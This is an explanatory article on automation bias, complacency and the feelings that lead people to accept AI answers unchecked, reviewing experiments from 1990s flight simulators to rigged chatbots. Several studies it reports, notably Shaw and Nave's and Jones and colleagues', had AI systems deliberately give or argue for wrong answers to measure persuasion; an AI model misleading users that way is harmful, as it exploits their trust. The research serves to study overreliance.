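# How feelings affect whether people check AI answers

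## What do automation bias, complacency and trust mean?

A person asks a chatbot what year a bridge opened and within seconds gets a date in a well-formed sentence. The date may well be right, but the person uses it without checking because they feel they already have the answer.

Psychologists and engineers were studying this sort of behaviour decades before chatbots existed, first among pilots and industrial plant operators, and later among doctors and officials who work with computer advice. Their central term is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead to two kinds of error. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a student copies a chatbot's wrong date for the opening of a bridge into a school essay. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, as when a chatbot's summary of a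 rental contract leaves out a penalty clause and the tenant, who has the full contract, never looks for one.

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. An early definition, from the coding manual NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System used to classify aircraft incidents, centred on a feeling: "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quoted it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* and complained that the term remained poorly defined. The experiments that followed mostly counted the failures operators missed, rather than measuring self-satisfaction.

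*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions are still in use, separates trust from reliance, which everyday speech hardly does. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. Beliefs influence the attitude, the attitude influences the person's intention, and circumstances then determine whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a student with ten minutes left may hand in a chatbot's answer without trusting it much. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did with right and wrong answers.

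Verification is any step a person takes to find out whether an answer is true, such as reworking a sum or opening a source. Rereading the answer is at best weak verification, because it adds no outside evidence. Chatbot researchers have added their own terms, including "cognitive surrender", which Shaw and Nave use for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

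### When acceptance is an error

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) call reliance appropriate when users rely on automation that gives accurate information and don't rely on it when the information is inaccurate. Users can therefore make a mistake either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
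|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Both errors have caused harm outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

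The rate at which a user accepts a chatbot's answers is, by itself, a poor measure of how well the user judges them. If a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right, a user who accepts them all makes ten errors, all of them overreliance. A second user has read that chatbots make mistakes and rejects ten answers at random. On average, nine of those are right and one is wrong. This user therefore rejects nine right answers and still accepts nine wrong ones, making eighteen errors despite seeming more critical. Rejecting answers reduces errors only when more of the rejected answers are wrong than right. To achieve that, a person needs to check the answers or have some signal, possibly a feeling, that tends to accompany errors.

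Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a machine's capabilities. Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts the machine and what it can do. Resolution is how finely their trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether they trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. Someone might trust a chatbot about as much as its average accuracy warrants, yet trust it equally on bridge dates, case law and drug doses. Their trust would then be wrong for any topic where the chatbot is much more or less accurate than average.

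The table doesn't show how a user reached a decision. Two people who accept the same correct date both fall in the top left cell, even if one looked it up in an encyclopaedia and the other didn't check it. Accepting answers unchecked does no harm until the machine is wrong. Researchers who want to tell the two people apart therefore have to watch whether they check or, as the experimenters of the 1990s did, plant wrong answers and see who accepts them.

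### The experiments of the 1990s

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

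In the earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, on 24 adults, the routine in the constant condition caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for half the participants and 56.25 per cent for the other half. Surprisingly, the two halves did not differ significantly in performance, though with so few people in each, a modest difference could have been missed. People apparently stopped watching a routine that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen about as readily as one that missed two, as long as the rate stayed steady. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first meet it, and that repetition strengthens that idea.

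In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people would miss the same events without a machine's help. Skitka described it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events, and half did not. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that conflicted with the gauges. Although the experimenters had said that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, students with the aid followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never followed it.

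The same students did better overall than those who worked unaided, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. By that measure using the aid was sensible, and the harm was concentrated in the dozen events where it was silent or wrong. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Believing that it was wrong nearly one time in five gave them good reason to check the gauges, but for the most part they did not. Those who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although they may have said this to excuse their mistakes.

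Other studies have found the same gap between what people think of a machine and how closely they watch it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency detected 53.4 per cent of the failures of a steadily reliable system, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what the questionnaire would suggest. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) gave 90 people traffic-route problems with AI advice. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less inclined to use it to lighten their workload, but they behaved more complacently. Those who expected the system to perform well were more inclined to use it this way, but did not behave more complacently. Researchers who measure only attitudes, or only inclinations, can therefore misjudge how people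 behave.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The operator in the simulator has limited attention and gives more of it to the manual tasks than to the gauges, which are monitored automatically. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may likewise never have looked at the dial that contradicts it, or may have looked without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both phenomena in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Skitka's data on training are somewhat more encouraging. In a second experiment, students who had learned about these particular errors still followed 2.59 wrong instructions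 out of six, but those given ordinary training followed 3.84.

Romeo and Conti report that researchers still disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and they use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction seems worth keeping for chatbots, because complacency involves monitoring something over time, and a person who asks a chatbot a single question isn't doing that.

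### Kinds of feeling

The attention account also fits a busy cockpit better than it fits a chatbot user, who isn't steering or managing fuel at the same time. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor only the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automated routine's reliability varied. Yet people accept chatbot answers without checking them even when nothing else is on the screen. According to Romeo and Conti, an earlier review had found automation bias in single-task settings and tied it to how hard the machine's output is to verify. So effort is part of the explanation. Another part could be that the person doesn't feel there is anything left to check.

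That sense is a metacognitive feeling, which is a feeling about one's own thinking, such as certainty, confusion or the sense of having understood. Affect, the general word for feelings, also includes moods and emotions. A mood is diffuse and can last for hours without being about anything in particular. An emotion is usually shorter and has an object, such as annoyance at a chatbot that got a date wrong yesterday. Someone in a foul mood who dislikes chatbots can feel just as strongly that the question about the bridge is settled. Moods may change how far people trust a machine, but they affect how people see all of its answers, whereas certainty is about one answer. Metacognitive feelings are therefore more likely to help a person tell wrong answers from right ones, if any feeling can.

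Trust can also have different grounds. Cognitive trust rests on evidence of reliability, such as the chatbot having been right about bridges before, while affective trust rests on liking or comfort. The two are hard to separate in practice, because two hundred good answers will make most people comfortable, and comfort based on a good record is not obviously a mistake. Comfort becomes a problem when it comes from something else, or when it continues after the record no longer justifies it.

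In their theory of trust, Lee and See described three processes by which people take in information about a machine. In the analytic process, a person weighs evidence about what the machine does and how it works. In the analogical process, a person uses the machine's reputation, rules or even its manners to place it in a familiar category, and expects it to perform as that category usually does. In the affective process, a person responds emotionally when the machine meets or violates expectations. Lee and See held that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse, and that trust is ultimately an affective response. One of their examples is a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire. After computers moved the work to a control room, the operator said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells".

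Much of Lee and See's evidence for the power of feelings comes from outside automation. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can keep their ability to reason yet do much worse than healthy people in a gambling task. Healthy players sweat slightly before a risky choice, and they begin to avoid such choices before they explicitly recognise them as risky. Lee and See took this as strong support for the view that emotion matters in decisions, and suggested that it may matter in the same way when people decide whether to rely on a machine. But relying on a machine can differ from gambling in an important way. Gamblers see each loss as it happens, so they can learn to feel uneasy about risky choices. A person who uses a wrong date for a bridge may never find out, and would then have no reason to feel more wary of the next wrong date.

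### Automation bias in current AI

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and define it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They conclude that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They explain it by people's preference for mental shortcuts, which they call a strong predictor of the bias.

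In the experiment they single out, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding about effort fits the older research on verification. The finding about attitudes is closer to feelings, but a favourable view of AI is an attitude people bring to the task, and someone who holds it may still have felt doubt about a particular suggestion and left it uncorrected.

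## How often do people accept wrong AI answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted wrong answers in a chatbot, much as Skitka's team had planted wrong instructions in a flight aid. In their first experiment, people who asked the chatbot about a puzzle and got a wrong answer adopted it about four times in five. Two more experiments gave similar figures, and the three together involved 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

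To interpret that figure, one has to know what the puzzles were like and how people do on them without a chatbot.

### Trick puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. On this view, people go with their intuitive answer unless a sense of conflict or uncertainty prompts them to deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, their name for reasoning that an AI does. People can use it for cognitive offloading, delegating part of the work while staying in charge of the rest, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, by contrast, they don't deliberate. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident output makes people less likely to scrutinise it and weakens the metacognitive signals that would normally prompt them to deliberate. Their theory therefore includes a claim about feelings, although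 the experiments mostly measured behaviour.

They adapted their seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, attribute this to the way $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Adding the two prices is enough to expose the wrong answer, so it is about as easy to check as an answer can be.

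In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. 121 of them worked alone, and the other 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. They could ask it about anything, but if they asked about the puzzle in front of them, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants then typed in their own final answer.

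| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened the chat** | n/a | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| **Followed its answer after opening the chat** | n/a | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| **Answered correctly (all puzzles)** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People opened the chat for only about half the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42 per cent of the puzzles where the chatbot would have given one. In the later experiments, the comparison groups followed 74.6 and 80.0 per cent of the wrong answers. A time limit lowered accuracy, and payment combined with feedback raised it, but the large gap in accuracy between puzzles where the AI was right and those where it was wrong did not disappear in either case.

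People rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3 per cent of the right ones, so nearly three quarters of the answers they rejected were wrong. Whatever led them to reject an answer therefore tended to accompany errors, but they still accepted about four in five wrong answers.

### What people would have answered anyway

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" before seeing it on the screen counts as following the chatbot, even though it didn't change their answer. People working alone got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong. If all those mistakes were the intuitive answer, and the people who opened the chat would have done as well alone as this group, about 54 per cent of them would have given the chatbot's wrong answer without seeing it. The actual rate was about 26 points higher. On these assumptions,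 the chatbot changed the answer in about a third of the cases in which people gave its wrong answer, and in the rest they may simply have agreed with it.

The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence because it comes from comparing groups that Shaw and Nave formed at random. When the available chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than among people without a chatbot. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave calls this the key finding because anyone would expect good advice to help, but here people did worse than they would have with no chatbot.

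This figure averages over all the puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chat and so never saw the wrong answer. If they did about as well on those as the unaided group, the whole loss fell on the puzzles they did ask about, and would be about 27 points there. That assumption could be wrong, since people may open the chat for exactly the puzzles they would have failed. But in the second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one, which somewhat supports the assumption.

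The same figures show that following the chatbot was not foolish. Average accuracy across right and wrong chatbot answers was about 51 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly better off. If people followed it at the same rates, they would break even with a chatbot that was right only about 36 per cent of the time. They also had little reason to suspect it, since most had probably used chatbots that solve such puzzles correctly, and nobody had told them that this one was rigged. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. But the participants skipped a check that would have taken a few seconds and caught most of the errors.

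### Did people stop thinking?

Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle correctly, which Shaw and Nave classify as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Surrender and offloading are mental processes, but neither the follow rate nor the fall in accuracy measures how much thought went into an answer. Someone who followed the chatbot could have read its explanation, tried to work through it and been persuaded.

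These labels fit the behaviour only loosely. Someone who thought hard but was talked into a wrong answer counts as having surrendered. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, despite delegating nothing in the end. It would be safer to call 73.2 per cent the rate at which people adopted wrong answers they had asked for, without assuming how many of them gave up thinking.

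Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, criticise the theory on different grounds. They agree that it captures something important but argue that it faces significant challenges as currently framed, and they defend a rival account, System 0, which they helped introduce in 2024. Their dispute with Shaw and Nave is about how to describe AI's place in human thinking, so it does not affect the accuracy figures.

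The confidence ratings come closest to a direct measure of feeling. On a scale from 0 to 100, people working alone rated their overall confidence at 65.3 on average, and people with the chatbot at 77.0. Confidence was almost 12 points higher with the chatbot but accuracy was only about 5 points higher, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

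Nave describes people as "confidently wrong" in the Capitol Forum interview. That goes a little beyond what the first experiment can support, because each person gave one confidence rating for all seven puzzles. Someone who was very sure of four answers and doubtful about three could give the same rating as someone who was fairly sure of everything. When Shaw and Nave later collected ratings for each puzzle, confidence still gave some indication of which answers were right. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from Wharton Executive Education, part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, suggests that the sense that something doesn't add up appears to be suppressed when AI is available. That may be true, but Shaw and Nave did not ask people whether they sensed this. Some participants may have done so and followed the chatbot anyway.

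### When people answer first

Experimenters can find out what people would have answered without an AI by asking them first. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, by choosing between two options and rating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first experiment, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence it still had.

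When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the assistant that had always been right and 48 per cent for the one that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback. People had evidently not become wary of an assistant that had argued for falsehoods in four conversations in a row.

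Jones and colleagues also found little advantage for an assistant that argued for the truth, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Shaw and Nave's participants did better at telling right from wrong, rejecting wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones. This is probably because the answers they saw were easier to check, and doubting an answer helps little if people can't test it themselves. Participants could catch a wrong price for the ball with simple arithmetic. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and the 90 students who tried them beforehand averaged 47 per cent correct, slightly worse than guessing.

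These conversations also suggest that failing to think isn't the only reason people accept wrong answers. In one of the experiments, full conversations persuaded people substantially more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. If participants had only wanted an answer to copy, the bare statement should have worked just as well. Something in the discussion persuaded them, whether argument, tone or both, and people can pay close attention to a discussion and still reach the wrong answer.

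### Stated trust and evidence of reliability

Shaw and Nave gave participants a three-item questionnaire about trust in AI. People who scored higher opened the chat more often, and a person one standard deviation above the average had more than three times the odds of following a wrong answer. Stated trust predicted behavior better here than the complacency questionnaire that Lee and See described, on which high scorers detected more failures. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and in the first experiment they got no feedback on their answers. Some might have reported high trust partly because they had just followed the chatbot several times and seen no sign of a mistake, so the correlation doesn't settle whether trust led people to follow it.

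Other traits mattered too. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition) were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they followed wrong answers about as often as anyone else. Only the pooled data from all three experiments clearly showed them resisting wrong answers they had asked for. People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did reject wrong answers more often in the first experiment.

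In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

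A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time, but participants bid only 6 cents more in the first case. They had some reason to bid low, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might do so badly, and many people dislike gambling. Still, those who had seen the tool fail only once seem to have undervalued it the most. On these figures, they relied on the tool too little, while Shaw and Nave's participants relied on AI too much when they followed wrong answers.

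Both groups might be using evidence sensibly enough when they have it. Anthis and colleagues showed participants each success and failure and then summarised the error rate, while Shaw and Nave's first participants received no such feedback. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of inaccuracy. Many people therefore seem to start out trusting a chatbot and to revise that trust when someone shows them a mistake.

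### Ordinary conversations

Shaw calls his experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI in everyday life (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). To study everyday use, researchers have to turn to records of real conversations.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of chatbot conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one from users who had agreed to have their chats collected. They paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to something checkable. A language model then sorted the replies into checking (asking for a source or confirmation), challenging (disputing or correcting the answer) and accepting (carrying on without visibly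 doing either). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the pairs and carried on in the other 71.3 per cent.

Biswas and Lin's 71.3 per cent and Shaw and Nave's 79.8 per cent measure different things. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right, and if most were, most of the acceptances were appropriate. They could also study only users who wrote back, so their figure leaves out anyone who closed the window after reading the answer, whether they then used it or checked it elsewhere. Someone who verifies an answer in another tab, finds it correct and carries on with the conversation counts as accepting it.

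Even the visible checks may be weak, because a user who asks "are you sure?" is consulting the same system that produced the answer. Answers also often appealed to evidence without giving users a link to open. Only 1.33 per cent of the answers in the released records contained a web address, although some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported. An automated count found that 31.9 per cent of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority. Biswas and Lin's own check of that count suggests that the true share may be nearer 21 per cent, which would still be about sixteen times the share with a web address.

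Scrutiny was also very uneven. Among conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged answers about 71 per cent of the time or more. Such conversations made up 14.0 per cent of those about technical help, compared with 5.2 per cent of those about writing. One possible reason is that users find out immediately when a program won't run, but get no similar feedback from a bland paragraph. Because of this variation, a single acceptance rate for chatbots in general is rather uninformative.

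The text of a conversation doesn't show everything people do between reading an answer and using it. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people on three tasks: ranking items for survival in an emergency, summarising an article and planning a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how far those errors carried over into the finished work. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy whole passages and return to its answers repeatedly. People who relied on it less read the task carefully first and often edited what they had pasted.

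The heavy reliers sometimes hesitated over a wrong answer and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then adopted the answer anyway. Biswas and Lin would probably have counted such a question as checking, while Shaw and Nave would have counted the outcome as surrender. These people seem to have felt doubt, which led to a kind of check, but one too weak to help. The setting may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary.

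### Professionals

None of these experiments followed professionals through their own work, where people know more and mistakes do more harm. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, studied physicians at several centres who had been using AI to examine the bowel. Shaw and Nave take it as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode how well physicians diagnose without it. If so, accepting AI advice could do harm even when the advice is right, since physicians who lose skill are less able to notice when the AI is wrong. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed over the same period. It also examined how physicians perform without AI, so it doesn't show how often they accept wrong advice. Shaw told Dolan that he and Nave want to study medical, legal and educational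 settings next.

### What a record of behaviour can show about feelings

Researchers often infer a state of mind from a pattern of behaviour. For example, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study time on maths problems and a decline in what students retain, and interprets this pattern as "the behavioral signature" of cognitive surrender across a whole population. Surrender would produce this pattern, but so would students who found the homework dull and knew they weren't learning it, or students who read a worked solution, felt that they understood it and moved on too soon.

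The same difficulty arises with a single answer. Suppose four people ask the rigged chatbot about the bat and the ball and then type "10 cents", so that a log of final answers has the same entry for all of them. Anna had already thought of 10 cents and felt confirmed. Ben had worked out 5 cents, but he felt unsure of his arithmetic when the chatbot gave a different answer, and he switched. Chloe didn't try the puzzle and felt no doubt about what she read. Dev didn't try it either, and he had an uneasy sense that there was a trick, but he wanted to finish.

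These differences affect whether people can use their feelings to catch errors. Dev has a feeling he could act on, but Anna and Chloe don't, so advice to stop whenever something feels wrong would not help them. Ben doubts himself a lot when he should doubt the chatbot, so taking his feelings more seriously might only make him surer that the mistake was his.

Better records would help researchers tell some of these people apart. Collecting people's first answers, as Jones and colleagues did, would distinguish Anna from Ben. Timing and keystrokes could show that Chloe and Dev didn't attempt the puzzle, and a switch to a search engine would reveal a check that doesn't appear in the conversation. But Chloe and Dev might behave identically, and to tell them apart a researcher would have to ask how sure they felt at that moment. Having to rate their certainty may make people start thinking again,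 though.

Even a good record of people's feelings would not show whether those feelings affect which answers they accept. Low doubt and high acceptance could go together because a lack of doubt stops people from checking, or because people who have decided not to check then dismiss their doubts. To find out, an experimenter has to change the feeling while keeping the answer the same, and see whether acceptance changes.

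## What makes an answer feel right enough to stop checking?

Psychologists have tried changing such feelings, mostly with answers that people worked out for themselves. They work in meta-reasoning, the study of how people monitor their own thinking and decide whether to continue. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare the process to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and turns the furnace on or off. A person registers how certain an answer feels and either acts on it or keeps thinking. People infer this certainty from cues, such as how quickly the answer came to them, often without knowing which cues they used.

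### From a first answer to a second thought

When someone reads the bat-and-ball puzzle, they get a rough impression of whether they can solve it, which affects whether they try. Then "10 cents" comes to mind, along with a feeling of rightness, the sense that a first answer is correct. If the feeling is strong, they write down 10 cents and move on. If it is weak, they are more likely to rework the problem. Their confidence then shifts as they consider other answers, until they settle on one or give up. An answer tends to feel right when it comes easily. Fluency, the ease with which something is read, understood or brought to mind, is the cue that researchers have studied most.

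Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested this account in 2011 with a two-response method. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, as fast as they could, and rated how right it felt. They then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a second answer. Participants changed 10 to 30 per cent of their answers, depending on the task, according to *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026). The more right an answer had felt, the less time they spent reconsidering it and the less likely they were to change it. Quick answers felt more right than slow ones.

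In one of these experiments, participants guessed which of two groups a person belonged to, using the odds for each group and a short description of the person. When the description pointed to one group and the odds to the other, participants answered more slowly, felt less sure and changed their answers more often. Their doubt reflected a real difficulty in the problem. In another experiment, participants judged logical arguments. Conclusions that fitted a simple rule of thumb felt more right, and participants rethought them less, whether or not they followed from the premises.

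In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) used the two-response method to find out when the feeling of rightness arises. In each of two experiments, 40 students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed logically. On half the trials, the experimenters slowed the mouse so that entering the first answer took about three seconds longer. If people judge an answer by how long it takes to give, the slow trials should have felt less right. On a seven-point scale, the average rating in the first experiment was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one. In the second, the averages were 4.48 and 4.57. Neither difference was statistically significant. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the feeling probably depends on how fast an answer comes to mind, not on how fast a person enters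 it.

They acknowledge that students may simply have discounted a delay that obviously had nothing to do with logic. The link with speed was also weak. Students who started moving the mouse sooner tended to feel surer, but the average correlation was only −0.17 in both experiments, so speed accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the feeling. The feeling was much more closely related to how long students then spent rethinking, with correlations of −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.42 in the second.

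However, rethinking improved accuracy only slightly. In the first experiment, about 60 per cent of first answers and 62 per cent of second answers were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The second experiment had similar results. Ackerman and Thompson note that people in two-response experiments often keep their first answer, so a correct final answer was usually correct from the start. Doubt can therefore make people think more without improving their answers. Someone who doubts the date a chatbot gives for a bridge is more likely to find the right one by looking it up than by thinking harder.

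### Changing the feeling but not the answer

The ease of reaching an answer might produce both the feeling that it is right and the decision to move on, without the feeling affecting that decision. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, tried to separate the effect of the feeling from that of ease. In each of two experiments, 64 people judged 32 logical arguments. After each answer, they saw a question containing an arbitrary percentage, either high (80 or 90) or low (10 or 20). They then rated how right their answer felt and said whether they would like another try.

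The arbitrary percentage came too late to affect how easily the answer had come to mind. It affected people's ratings but not whether they wanted another try, while the speed of the original answer predicted both. This makes it harder to argue that the feeling controls what people do. Wang and Thompson suggest that fluency, or how easily an answer comes to mind, explains why the ratings and the wish for another try are related.

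Another possibility is that the percentages changed only the ratings. Someone who has just seen "90" may write down a higher number without feeling any surer. Wang and Thompson describe one theory of such effects, in which the first number distorts how people use the scale. But they also cite a memory experiment in which irrelevant percentages did change behaviour. People who saw a high number were more confident that they would remember a pair of words, and chose to restudy fewer of the pairs.

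Hu and colleagues tried to weaken the feeling of rightness more naturally by giving people moral dilemmas in a foreign language. In their first study, people using the foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure and reversed more of their decisions. In the second, the effect on how sure people felt varied with their proficiency and with the set of dilemmas. A foreign language also makes reading harder and may dull emotions, so it changes more than the feeling of rightness. But in both studies, a weaker feeling went with longer rethinking and more reversals, even though the dilemmas had no agreed correct answer. The feeling therefore predicts well when people stop, but the evidence that it causes them to stop is mixed.

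### Settling for less certainty

When a question doesn't produce a quick answer, people have to decide when they have thought for long enough. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) reviews models of how they do so. People are usually less sure of their slow answers than their quick ones, which contradicts the simplest model. In that model, a person sets a target, such as being 80 per cent sure, and works until they reach it, so they should be about equally sure of quick and slow answers. The model also implies that someone who can't reach the target would go on thinking forever.

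Ackerman's diminishing criterion model (2014) accounts for both problems. Under this model, people lower their standard as time passes and also limit how long they will spend. Someone might want to be 90 per cent sure of an answer after ten seconds but accept 50 per cent after a minute. Ackerman tested the model with puzzles in which people had to find one word that forms a phrase with each of three others (for "rocking", "wheel" and "high", the answer is "chair"). Participants rated their confidence every 15 seconds. It generally rose as they worked, but they ended up less sure of the answers that took longest. Ackerman and Thompson report that final confidence could be as low as 20 per cent, even when participants could have answered "I don't know".

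Later studies found the same pattern outside such puzzles. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* (Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov) applied the model to real web searches, which are closer to what people now do with chatbots.

How often people admit they don't know depends a good deal on the type of question. Ackerman's 2014 participants opted out of about 25 per cent of the word puzzles and got about 55 per cent of their submitted answers right. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, they opted out only 7 per cent of the time, although only about 35 per cent of their answers were right. Trick questions rarely make people feel stuck. The newer work, three experiments with 596 people, suggests that people also have a fairly stable level of confidence below which they opt out. This level hardly changed with the incentives,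 the type of task, the time spent or whether the option was labelled "don't know", "skip" or "help".

If opening a chatbot is like choosing "help", people may tend to open one when their own confidence has fallen below that level. They would then have little of their own to compare its answer with. This is a guess, since Ackerman studied how people stop working on a problem, not how they judge the help they get.

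The model does describe one kind of uncritical acceptance well. Ackerman and Thompson point out that a person may give the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle because it feels right, because it feels doubtful but good enough, or because getting it right isn't worth the effort. Of the four people who typed the chatbot's "10 cents", Chloe felt no doubt, while Dev had doubts but accepted the answer because his standard was low enough by then.

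### Answers that someone else wrote

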